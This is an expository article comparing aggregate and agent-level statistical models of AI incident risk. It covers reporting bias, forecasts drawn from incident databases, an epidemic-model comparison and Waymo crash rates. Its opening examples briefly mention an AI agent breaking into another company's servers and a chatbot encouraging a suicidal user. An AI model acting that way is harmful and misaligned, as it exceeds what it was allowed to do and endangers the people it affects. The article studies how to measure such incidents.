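# Aggregate and agent-level models of AI incident risk

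## What the two kinds of model are

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. A driverless car hits a pedestrian, a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, a software agent breaks into another company's servers. Companies, insurers and regulators want to know how many such events to expect and how bad the worst could be, and the models that can help them come in two families. An aggregate model works with totals, averages or rates for a whole population or system: incidents per month, crashes per million miles, the chance per year of a catastrophe. An agent-level model follows each user, deployment, organisation or AI agent separately and adds up the results. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools. The "agent" of an agent-level model is whatever individual the modeller tracks, often a person or a firm.)

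A model can be good for estimating how bad the total harm from AI incidents could get in one year but useless for estimating how bad things could get for one particular user or deployment. The reverse is also possible.

### Incidents, exposure and rates

Definitions of an incident depend on what counts as harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which presents definitions that experts and policymakers took more than 18 months to settle, lists injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI system may lead to the harm "directly or indirectly", so the net is wide. For an event that is only potentially harmful the OECD uses the term "AI hazard". A driverless car that stops a metre short of a cyclist would be one, and "near miss" is the plainer name for it. (This "hazard" has nothing to do with the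 hazard rate, a statistical term explained below.)

A number of incidents means little without the amount of activity behind it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The analyst chooses the unit of exposure, such as users, conversations, miles or agent runs, and the incident rate is the number of incidents per unit. The choice matters because someone who has a thousand conversations a year adds one to a count of users and a thousand to a count of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want the analyst to specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts, and over what period before counting anything.

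Nobody observes the incident rate directly. Public databases hold reports, mostly from the news, and the number of reports is a product:

$$C = E \times r \times s$$

Here $C$ is the reported count, $E$ the exposure, $r$ the incident rate and $s$ the share of incidents that somebody reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) name the same three factors in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* and warn that any of them could cause a rise in reports. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, 2 in every million lead to harm, and the press reports a tenth of the cases. That makes 20 harms and 2 reports. The next year there are 40 million conversations, the developer has halved the rate, and the press, now interested, reports a quarter of the cases. That makes 40 harms and 10 reports. Reports have risen fivefold and harms have doubled, although each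 conversation is half as likely to lead to harm.

The share of incidents reported, $s$, is the hardest factor to estimate, and it differs from company to company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of incident records with corporate filings, notes that the databases miss whatever the media miss and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Mengesha and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing two periods instead of estimating a level. If $s$ stays constant, it cancels from the ratio of one year's count to the next, and the analyst needs only the growth of exposure to recover the growth of the rate. It does not cancel if media attention has surged between the two years.

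### Models of totals and rates

The simplest aggregate model is a regression on a series of counts. To study fraud and other incidents involving deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used one of this general form:

$$\log \mu_t = \log E_t + a + b M_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is the expected number of incidents in month $t$, $E_t$ the exposure and $M_t$ an index of media attention, for which they took Google searches for "deepfake". The exposure term, called an offset, has a fixed weight of one, so twice the exposure means twice the expected count. The constant $a$ holds the underlying rate, and $b$ absorbs the part of the count that moves with publicity. All of this stands or falls with the measure of exposure. Abraham and colleagues had no record of how many people make deepfakes, so they counted the stars that users had given to eight software repositories and let each star lose half its weight every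 24 months. That is a long way from attempted frauds, and they concluded themselves that such pipelines, without expert judgement on top, are inadequate for determining risk.

Count series need counts. For an event that has never happened, modellers turn to the hazard rate $h(t)$, the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The probability that it has happened by time $T$ is

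$$P(T) = 1 - e^{-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt}$$

A constant hazard $h$ of 1% a year gives a probability of at least one incident of about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. The formula is simple, but people disagree about the value of $h$ and whether it rises or falls as the technology changes.

System dynamics is the most ambitious member of the family. Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, describe it as a way of modelling continuous systems through stocks, flows and causal loops, suited to high-level behaviour with delays. A stock is anything that accumulates. Sterman (2009), in *Business Dynamics*, gives the basic equation:

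$$\frac{d(\text{Stock})}{dt} = \text{Inflow} - \text{Outflow}$$

Suppose new releases of AI products add $n$ faults a month, each unrepaired fault causes $m$ incidents a month, and developers repair $c$ faults for every incident. The number of unrepaired faults in deployed products, $F$, then changes at the rate $n - cmF$. This creates feedback, because more faults cause more incidents, which prompt more repairs. The system settles when repairs match new faults, at $n/c$ incidents a month. With 10 new faults a month and one repair for every two incidents, that is 20 incidents a month whatever the value of $m$, because faults that cause more incidents are repaired sooner. A regression on past incident counts would show the steady 20 a month but not the feedback that keeps it there.

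### Models of individuals

The plainest agent-level model treats individuals as independent. Individual $i$ suffers harm in a given year with probability $p_i$, which may depend on age, illness, hours of use or anything else the modeller has data on, and the total is a sum:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i, \qquad X_i = 1 \text{ with probability } p_i, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Nothing passes from one individual to another. In an agent-based model, by contrast, the individuals act by rules and affect one another. Bonabeau (2002), in *Agent-based modeling*, set out the principles with examples from flows, organisations and markets, and in an interview with Rothfeder, in *Expert Voice*, he described the approach as building a system from the bottom up, from its constituent units, where a top-down model looks only at aggregate properties. A small version of such a rule is

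$$p_i(t+1) = 1 - (1-q_i)\prod_{j \neq i}\bigl(1-\beta_{ij}\,x_j(t)\bigr)$$

where $q_i$ is the individual's own background risk, $x_j(t)$ equals 1 if individual $j$ is in trouble at time $t$ and 0 if not, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the chance that $j$ passes the trouble on to $i$. For two individuals with no contact, $\beta_{ij}$ is zero.

People use interacting models when they suspect emergent behaviour. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use the term for behaviour of a whole system that arises from interaction and that nobody could deduce from the individual components. Interacting models need more data than independent ones. The independent model needs $N$ probabilities, while the interacting one in principle needs a number for every pair of agents, and the modeller usually has to guess most of them.

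The two kinds of model lie on a continuum. If we replace each neighbour's actual state $x_j$ with the average state of the whole population and give everyone the same parameters, the rule above reduces to a single equation for that average, which is a mean-field model. *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* (Rahmandad and Sterman, 2008) describes the stages from the most aggregate to the most detailed: smooth equations for whole groups, equations that count whole people and include chance, models that track each person's history but ignore relationships, and models with an explicit network of contacts. Hybrid models use equations for some parts of a problem and simulated individuals for others.

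### One hundred million users

Suppose an AI product has 100 million users, and each faces on average a one-in-a-million chance of severe harm per year. The expected number of harms is then 100 a year, and three different situations would fit these figures.

In the first world, everyone has the same risk and the harms are independent. The yearly total almost exactly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Most years have between 80 and 120 harms, and the probability of more than 200 harms in a year is about $5 \times 10^{-19}$.

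Now concentrate the risk. Let 0.1% of the users, 100,000 people, carry all of it, while the rest are perfectly safe. Each person in the small group faces one chance in 1,000 per year, a thousand times the average. The total hardly notices. For independent harms its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(H) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = \mu - \sum_i p_i^2$$

with $\mu$ the expected total, here 100. Equal risks make the last sum 0.0001; concentrated risks make it 0.1. So the variance falls from just under 100 to 99.9, and concentration makes the total very slightly *more* predictable. That surprises people who expect a vulnerable minority to mean a greater chance of a disastrous year.

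In the third world, the risk is again spread evenly, but half of it comes from a shared fault, such as a bad update that reaches everyone on the same day. The fault has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and harms 5,000 users when it does. That contributes 50 harms a year on average, and independent accidents contribute the other 50. The mean is still 100, and each user still faces one chance in a million. But years without the fault now have about 50 harms, and one year in a hundred has about 5,050.

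| Pattern of risk | Expected harms per year | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of more than 200 harms | Yearly risk of the user most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 100 | 10 | about 5 in 10 billion billion | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Concentrated in 0.1% of users | 100 | 10 | slightly lower still | 1 in 1,000 |
| Half from a shared fault | 100 | about 500 | about 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

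Heterogeneity, meaning differences in risk between individuals, determines who gets hurt by shaping the tail (the rare, extreme end) of the distribution of individual risk, while dependence determines how many people can get hurt at once by shaping the tail of the total. Even very weak dependence can greatly increase the variation in the total. In the world with the shared fault, the correlation between any two users' outcomes is about 0.000025, which is too small for any study of individual users to detect. But there are so many pairs of users that this correlation multiplies the standard deviation of the total by fifty.

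It would be wrong to conclude that only an agent-level model can handle the bad year. A modeller who simulates all 100 million users, each with a perfectly measured risk, and draws their fates independently will get a total that never exceeds 200. A modeller with one line of aggregate algebra can get it right:

$$H = B + 5000\,F$$

where $B$ is a Poisson variable with mean 50 and $F$ equals 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Such a term is a common shock, one cause that hits many users at the same time, and an aggregate model can include it if its builder knows of one. Past data may not help. Ten years of records have a 90% chance of containing no shared fault at all, and whoever fits a model to them will estimate a mean of 50, half the true figure, and a negligible chance of disaster. Following individuals does help if the builder writes down which of them depend on the same software,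 because then the possibility of a shared fault is hard to overlook. The work is done by that list of dependencies, though, and someone could draw it up without simulating anybody.

The same gap between parts and total appears in company policy. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, described a catastrophe as an AI model directly causing devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that several models might each stay below the threshold but exceed it together. Testing models one at a time is a way to estimate each $p_i$, but not how the failures combine.

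### Rahmandad and Sterman's comparison

Harms can also cluster because one case causes the next, as in an epidemic. Modellers have compared the two families most carefully for contagion. Rahmandad and Sterman ran the classic experiment, motivated partly by a dispute over smallpox. In 2002 Kaplan, Craft and Wein used differential equations to study a smallpox attack on a large city and found that vaccinating everybody would save more lives than tracing and vaccinating contacts. Halloran and colleagues used an agent-based model, found that tracing was better, and attributed the difference to unrealistic mixing in the equations. Kaplan and his co-authors then put Halloran's parameters into their own equations and closely reproduced the agent-based results. They concluded that the disagreement came from the inputs rather than the type of model.

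To isolate the type of model, Rahmandad and Sterman gave both kinds the same inputs. They started from the SEIR model, in which everyone is susceptible, exposed, infected or removed (recovered or dead). New infections occur at the rate

$$f = (c_E i_E E + c_I i_I I)\,\frac{S}{N}$$

where $S$, $E$ and $I$ are the numbers of susceptible, exposed and infected people, $N$ is the population, each $c$ is a number of contacts per day and each $i$ the chance that a contact transmits the disease. The factor $S/N$ is the mean-field assumption: anyone may meet anyone. People leave the exposed and infected groups at constant hazard rates, after 15 days on average in each. With these numbers one early case infects 4.125 others, a figure known as $R_0$.

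The agent-based version had 200 people, two of them exposed at the start. Rahmandad and Sterman placed them in five kinds of contact network. In one, everybody could meet everybody. In another, each person had about ten randomly chosen links. A scale-free network had a few highly connected hubs, and a small-world network had tight local clusters with occasional long-range links. In a lattice, people could contact only their ten nearest neighbours on a ring. Rahmandad and Sterman ran 1,000 simulations of each network with identical people and another 1,000 with people whose contact rates differed.

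The two kinds of model agreed well on when the epidemic peaked. The equations predicted a peak at day 48, which was inside the range covering 95% of the simulations in all ten combinations. They predicted that 27% of the population would be infected at the peak, which was inside the range for every network except the small world and the lattice. But their prediction that 98% of the population would be infected in total was inside the range in only three combinations. Differences between people lowered the total in every network, by 10 percentage points on average, because the most sociable people caught the disease early, spread it fast and then stopped being infectious, leaving a less sociable population behind.

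Between 1.8% and 6.8% of the simulated epidemics also died out before reaching a tenth of the population, which cannot happen in the equations when $R_0$ is above one. This supports including chance in a model, but only partly supports following individuals, because equations with random events would also produce a spread of outcomes, as Rahmandad and Sterman say. Averages are least reliable when few people are infected. *Integrating Agent-Based and Compartmental Models for Infectious Disease Modeling* (2024) describes an earlier comparison in which disease moved between cities more slowly when individual simulated passengers carried it than when an equation spread it evenly along every route.

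The spread of outcomes matters more for catastrophic risk than the average does. In the scale-free network with varied people, 80% of the population caught the disease on average. If 200 people had each caught it independently with that probability, the share infected would have had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. In the simulations it was 22, and the 95% range ran from 1% of the population to 92%. Contagion correlated people's outcomes, as the shared fault does in the example of the 100 million users, but without any outside shock. The experiment is of little use for studying rarer outcomes, since an event with a probability of one in 10,000 will usually not appear in 1,000 runs.

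Rahmandad and Sterman next treated individual simulations as if they were real epidemics and fitted the equations to the cumulative cases. The fit was close, with a median $R^2$ of at least 0.985 in every combination, but the estimated parameters were wrong. The median estimate of $R_0$ was 2.27 for the scale-free network with varied people and 1.35 for the lattice, while the simulations used 4.125. The equations could reproduce an epidemic slowed by clustering only with parameters that made the disease less contagious than it was. A fitted aggregate model of this kind may therefore match past cases closely and still be misleading about the effects of an intervention.

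The choice of model can change a decision about whether to intervene. Rahmandad and Sterman had contacts fall as known cases rose, through quarantine or caution. In the scale-free network, this spared 75% of the population from infection if people were alike, but only 59% if they differed. A quarantine whose cost lies between those two benefits is worth imposing only if people are alike.

Simulating individuals takes computing time and, more importantly, the modeller's attention. The equations have four variables in total, while the agent-based model has four for every person, plus their contacts. A modeller who concentrates on this detail has less time for testing assumptions or adding feedback. Rahmandad and Sterman thought the extra detail was often not worth it, at least where data on the network are poor. They deliberately used the crudest version of the equations to make the differences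 between the models as large as possible; modellers can add compartments for age, place or contact rate. *On the Effect of Missing Transmission Chain Information in Agent-Based Models* (2025) still lists limited capacity to represent individual differences as a weakness of the equation-based approach, and it plainly is one for questions about who infects whom. But feedback had a much larger effect on the size of the epidemic. Moving from the equations to a model of varied people in a scale-free network reduced the share infected from 98% to 80%, while letting contacts fall as cases rose, in the same four equations, reduced it from 98% to 19%.

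## Forecasting the number of reported AI incidents

The simplest way to forecast AI incidents is to take the number reported in each past month or year and extend the series. Such a model contains only a total that changes over time, with no users, companies or causes. Forecasters take their totals mainly from two public databases. The larger can list more incidents in one month than the smaller lists in a year.

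### Two databases of news reports

Human editors at the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, review submitted news reports and merge all reports of the same event into one incident. By October 2025 the database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, and notes that the database does not adjudicate every claim. The database's totals therefore include near misses and unproven allegations.

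The OECD's monitor is automated and covers many languages. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then identifies incidents and hazards among these events and records incidents separately from hazards.

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, the latest full year, up from 233 in 2024. The count was under 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Stanford HAI prefers the AI Incident Database, though it is smaller, because its records are stable, but warns that human review is slow and favours English-language media and prominent cases. The database's editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so past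 totals may change.

### From reports to phases

Abraham and colleagues made the most careful attempt so far to model the number of reported AI incidents. Their idea came from public health, where officials had to act on incomplete case numbers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their series for driverless cars has 75 incidents, drawn from 565 reports, between July 2014 and February 2025. No month has more than four incidents, and 57% of months have none.

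They began by correcting for delay. A crash in January may not reach the database until June, so the latest months always look too quiet. Abraham and colleagues measured the gap between each incident and its reports, which averaged 170 days, and scaled up the recent counts. In its simplest form the correction is

$$\hat n_t = \frac{n_t}{F(T-t)}$$

where $n_t$ is the number of incidents from month $t$ known so far, $T$ is the present and $F(d)$ is the share of reports that arrive within a time $d$. If half of all reports arrive within two months, three known incidents from two months ago become six. For deepfakes Abraham and colleagues capped the correction at a factor of five, which still means that one incident in the latest month could enter the series as five.

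Abraham and colleagues next divided the incident counts by exposure, measured as the miles that companies report driving autonomously in California. The mileage data cover only December 2020 to November 2024, so they could not calculate a rate for 80 of the 128 months. Over the four years with mileage data, raw counts were flat while incidents per million miles declined. They took this as a sign that incidents continued because companies drove more, not because the driving became more dangerous. However, the decline had a p-value of 0.27, so it could easily be due to chance.

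Their adjustment for media attention was similarly uncertain. For deepfakes, a rise of one standard deviation in Google searches was associated with 88% more reported incidents (p = 0.12). They made no adjustment for cars, reasoning that bursts of coverage after a fatal crash are too short to bias the series.

Finally, they sorted the months into six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. They assigned the phases using simple rules based on how far a month's count lies from the average and whether the last three months show a rising trend. They also fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats each month's count as the product of an unobserved state and estimates that state. They gave it six states to match the phases, but the car series has only five different values (0 to 4), and the fit degenerated.

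These labels are less informative than they sound. Two of the phases never occur. The series averages 0.62 incidents a month, so a month with a single incident is above average, by 0.44 standard deviations. If there is no upward trend, that month counts as "endemic". Whether it is "mitigated" depends on where the analyst sets the upper threshold, and moving that threshold across 0.44 reclassifies 26 months, a fifth of the series.

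### A forecast with negative incidents

To project the car series forward, Abraham and colleagues chose an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, a standard tool for series that drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t - 0.954\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is the count in month $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is the forecast error in that month. The equation amounts to a slow-moving average. Each new forecast equals the old one plus 4.6% of the latest error, since $1 - 0.954 = 0.046$. In February 2025 the corrected count was four incidents, the highest in the series, which raised the forecast by only about 0.15.

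The forecast was 0.8 incidents a month for each of the next twelve months, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. The interval includes impossible negative values because it assumes symmetrical, bell-shaped errors, which is a poor assumption for counts near zero. Abraham and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended a model made for counts. A Poisson distribution with the same mean would give a 45% chance of a month with no incidents, a 5% chance of three or more and a 1% chance of four or more.

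A better distribution would not have helped with their other series, which contains 296 deepfake incidents up to September 2025. They fitted three forecasting models to it and got three futures:

| Model | Forecast per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |

The lowest and highest forecast intervals do not overlap. The Gaussian process returns towards the long-run average, while Prophet extends the recent trend, and 103 months of data were not enough to show which was right. Abraham and colleagues gave the mean of the three forecasts, 9.3, as a central estimate but advised planning for separate scenarios. That advice seems right, because the models disagree by much more than the uncertainty that any of them reports.

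### A check against compulsory reports

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to test news-based incident counts. California requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days, whether or not it makes the news. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025 and found a correlation of 0.12 between the monthly counts. Shifting one series by two months to allow for delays in news coverage raised the correlation to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

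They then sorted both series into phases by the same rules. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, where chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfection, was

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.06$$

The clearest failure concerns Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the California records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the following six months, because the press was writing about Cruise. The rise was well within the range of chance, but a regulator who watched only the database would have seen no sign that the suspension had reduced collisions. The case also casts doubt on the decision not to adjust car incidents for media coverage.

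This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the database. The two records count different things, since California's includes minor bumps, while the database's car series includes allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. The database's monthly counts are also so small that most of their variation could be chance. Their variance over the full series is 0.75, and a Poisson process with the same mean would have a variance of 0.62. Even a database that followed the true rate perfectly could therefore correlate with it at only about $\sqrt{0.13/0.75} \approx 0.42$. The observed correlation of 0.12 is lower than that, but it is weaker evidence against the database than it first appears.

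Abraham and colleagues proposed supplementing the statistics with a panel of experts. When Abraham and colleagues read the reports, they could identify Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, and Cruise's arrival in 2022 and exit in 2023. Cruise's arrival and exit matched important changes in the collision records. But they had already analysed those records, so the example illustrates what experts might do rather than testing it. The case against relying on the statistics alone is much better supported than the case for adding the panel.

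### The forecast of a 6- to 11-fold rise

A bolder forecast came from a team that won an AI forecasting hackathon. The team predicted that recorded incidents would increase 6- to 11-fold within five years. It used annual totals from the AI Incident Database and fitted a Poisson regression which, leaving out some smoothing terms, has the form

$$\log \mu_t = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\,t - 2021)$$

where $\mu_t$ is the expected total in year $t$. The last term allows growth to change pace in 2021, when the counts took off. Because the equation is for the logarithm, the total is multiplied by a constant factor every year, about 1.44 in the published forecast. A second regression divided the total among seven types of risk, and random simulations produced the uncertainty range. The team also added constraints that stop the forecast from falling.

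The median forecast for 2030 was 1,902 incidents, with a 90% interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The headline compares that interval with 215 incidents, the 2024 count in the team's table. Measured from the table's 2025 forecast of 302, the five-year rise is 4- to 8-fold.

| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 7% |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 19% |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 5% |
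| 2025 | 302 | 362 | 17% |

The first three rows are the team's own backtests, with the model fitted only to earlier years. The last row compares its forecast for 2025 with the count from Stanford HAI. Every forecast was too low, including the one for 2025, even though the team's method could use part of that year's data. Later additions to the database explain some of the gap, since Stanford HAI's figure for 2024 is also higher than the team's, 233 against 215. Still, the latest count is evidence against the view that the forecast was alarmist. If reported incidents kept growing by 55% a year, as they did between 2024 and 2025, there would be about 3,300 in 2030, well above the team's upper limit.

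The model's results for the three test years, 2022 to 2024, do not show that it is reliable. It was more accurate overall than a naive baseline, the average of the last three years scaled up by recent growth, but only because of 2024. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023. The team also tuned the width of the model's 90% interval until it contained all three test years, so this coverage is not evidence that the interval is right.

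The forecasts by type have been less accurate. The team expected misinformation incidents to rise from 40 in 2024 to 64 in 2025, and discrimination and toxicity incidents to rise from 26 to 37. But Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, found that reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. The model also sets no upper limit on reported incidents, although the team expected growth to level off once AI is in use everywhere. Human editors handled seven incidents a week in 2025 and would need to handle 37 a week in 2030 to record the number in the median forecast.

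### Trends under a stable bias

Defenders of these models can reply that if the share of incidents that get reported stays constant, reported counts still show the relative change from one year to the next. Researchers studying trends in chatbot incidents involving self-harm rely on this reasoning. Reporting alone could explain the 2025 rise only if coverage had grown by more than half in a single year. The defenders' case is also stronger because both databases show a sharp increase, although one uses human editors and the other uses software.

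The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident count both depend on news reports, so a surge of media interest would inflate both. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that greater media scrutiny accounts for part of the rise. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, as one would expect if the press were simply writing more about AI. The rules for counting incidents also change. The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports under what it calls a "growing rule set", and the OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate method for the period before November 2024, so the OECD's series may contain a break.

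Media attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share, some take a shrinking share, and others come and go. A fall in reported misinformation might mean that there is less misinformation or that the media have less interest in it.

The reply is therefore fairly good for comparing one year with the next but poor for a forecast to 2030, because press interest, editorial rules and reporting laws are all likely to change over five years.

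### Extremes in a series of counts

Even if the bias were stable, these models would be poor guides to catastrophe because they count every incident equally. Abraham and colleagues point out that their model gives an early academic demonstration of a deepfake the same weight as a coordinated fraud worth millions. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Editors who merge reports of the same event would record that as one incident or a few. The total number of incidents could therefore fall even in the year with the most harm on record.

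The obvious way to account for severity is to weight incidents by it, and Abraham and colleagues tried this on the car series. They gave negligible incidents a weight of 1, minor ones 3, substantial ones 10 and severe ones 50. Of the 75 incidents, 33 were negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe, so the choice of 50 as the top weight did not affect the result. The ratings were also poorly suited to this purpose because they came from a field on national-security impact, in which even known fatal crashes did not count as severe.

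None of the 75 incidents was severe, so there is almost no data for estimating how often severe incidents occur. If each incident has the same independent chance of being severe, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is zero to about 4%. At the forecast rate of 0.8 incidents a month, that range runs from no severe incidents at all to one every two or three years.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that small incidents may still give warning, since every serious incident may have less serious antecedents. This is plausible for harms that grow gradually, such as fraud, and it is a good reason to investigate a type of incident that is spreading quickly. But estimating the probability of a severe incident this way requires the ratio of small incidents to severe ones, which the data don't provide.

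The series are even less useful for estimating an individual's risk. As with the 100 million users, the total does not show whether a small group bears most of the risk, and neither database records how many people used a system without being harmed.

If a harm has never occurred, a Poisson model fitted to its yearly counts predicts zero events in every future year. That forecast is not credible, because ten years without an event rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year at 95% confidence. Even this bound assumes that the systems of ten years ago were as dangerous as today's.

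## Driverless cars, crash rates per mile and simulated collisions

Data on driverless cars include the amount of driving that ended without harm, which news-based databases lack. American companies must report these cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo, the largest operator, publishes the miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. Developers also simulate single encounters between a car and other road users, so both aggregate and agent-level models have more data here than elsewhere in AI.

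### The rule of three

The aggregate model treats all of a fleet's miles as interchangeable. If crashes of some kind happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, the number $k$ in $n$ miles follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda n)^k e^{-\lambda n}}{k!}$$

The chance of no crash at all is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A fleet with a clean record may still have a rate above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

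$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for any unit of exposure, not only miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, used equivalent mathematics to ask how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need

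$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have taken 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than putting a ceiling on it, would take about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before they put the cars on sale.

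Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its *Safety Impact* data hub. It drove more than 100 million of those in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million in about another week. But Waymo drove these miles as a business, with passengers on board and pedestrians in the road, so RAND's point about proof before release still holds.

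Waymo's record includes a death. *Data*, an Arizona news article on Waymo's crashes, describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and fell, and was then hit by another car, which drove off. Few people would blame Waymo, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of blame, so this one counts too. With one death, the upper bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.74/n$, and the mileage needed rises to 435 million. The mileage needed also depends on the human death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At the higher rate, 214 million miles without a death would be enough.

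### Waymo's crashes against human drivers'

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare properly. The latest of Waymo's peer-reviewed studies, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human drivers' rates of police-reported crashes. In the study, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's own summary reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections.

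Waymo has since extended the comparison to all 271.3 million miles. Its published reductions imply that human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with injuries over that distance, while its own cars had about 183. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are 58 and 3. With only three such crashes, a Poisson model gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the expected number, which corresponds to a reduction of about 85% to 99% if the benchmark is right.

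The company being tested produced all of these figures. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an independent check in *Rise of the machines*, a paper from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that has not yet passed peer review. They took every crash report that driverless-car companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and read the descriptions. Companies have to report trivial scrapes that a human driver would never mention, so the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. They answered no for 78% of the 736 crashes. The rest include 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. The researchers compared these with crashes in 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas.

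| Worst injury in the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 118 | 0.37 (0.27–0.49) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Death | 0 | 1.1 | not estimable |
| All, including unknown severity | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

The two teams found similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, even though their benchmarks for human drivers are far apart. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.49. For San Francisco the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. Waymo gives most weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues averaged over whole urban areas and made no such adjustment, but they also dropped the mildest of Waymo's crashes. These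 choices nearly cancel in the total, but not in San Francisco, where the reduction is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by theirs. Both reductions are large, but one is tenfold and the other about fourfold, so the exact figure for a particular city is doubtful.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. A driverless fleet's record includes every crash that involves one of its cars, so a fair human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so using the first figure as the benchmark would overstate a driverless car's crash risk relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

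An insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, reviewed in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for a tougher benchmark, drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. So newer cars explain little of the gap. The gap might shrink more if Waymo were compared with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury count, since 31 of its 64 crashed cars in Teoh and colleagues' data had nobody inside. But that can't be the main explanation, because crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and airbags go off in empty cars too.

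### What the rates can say about deaths

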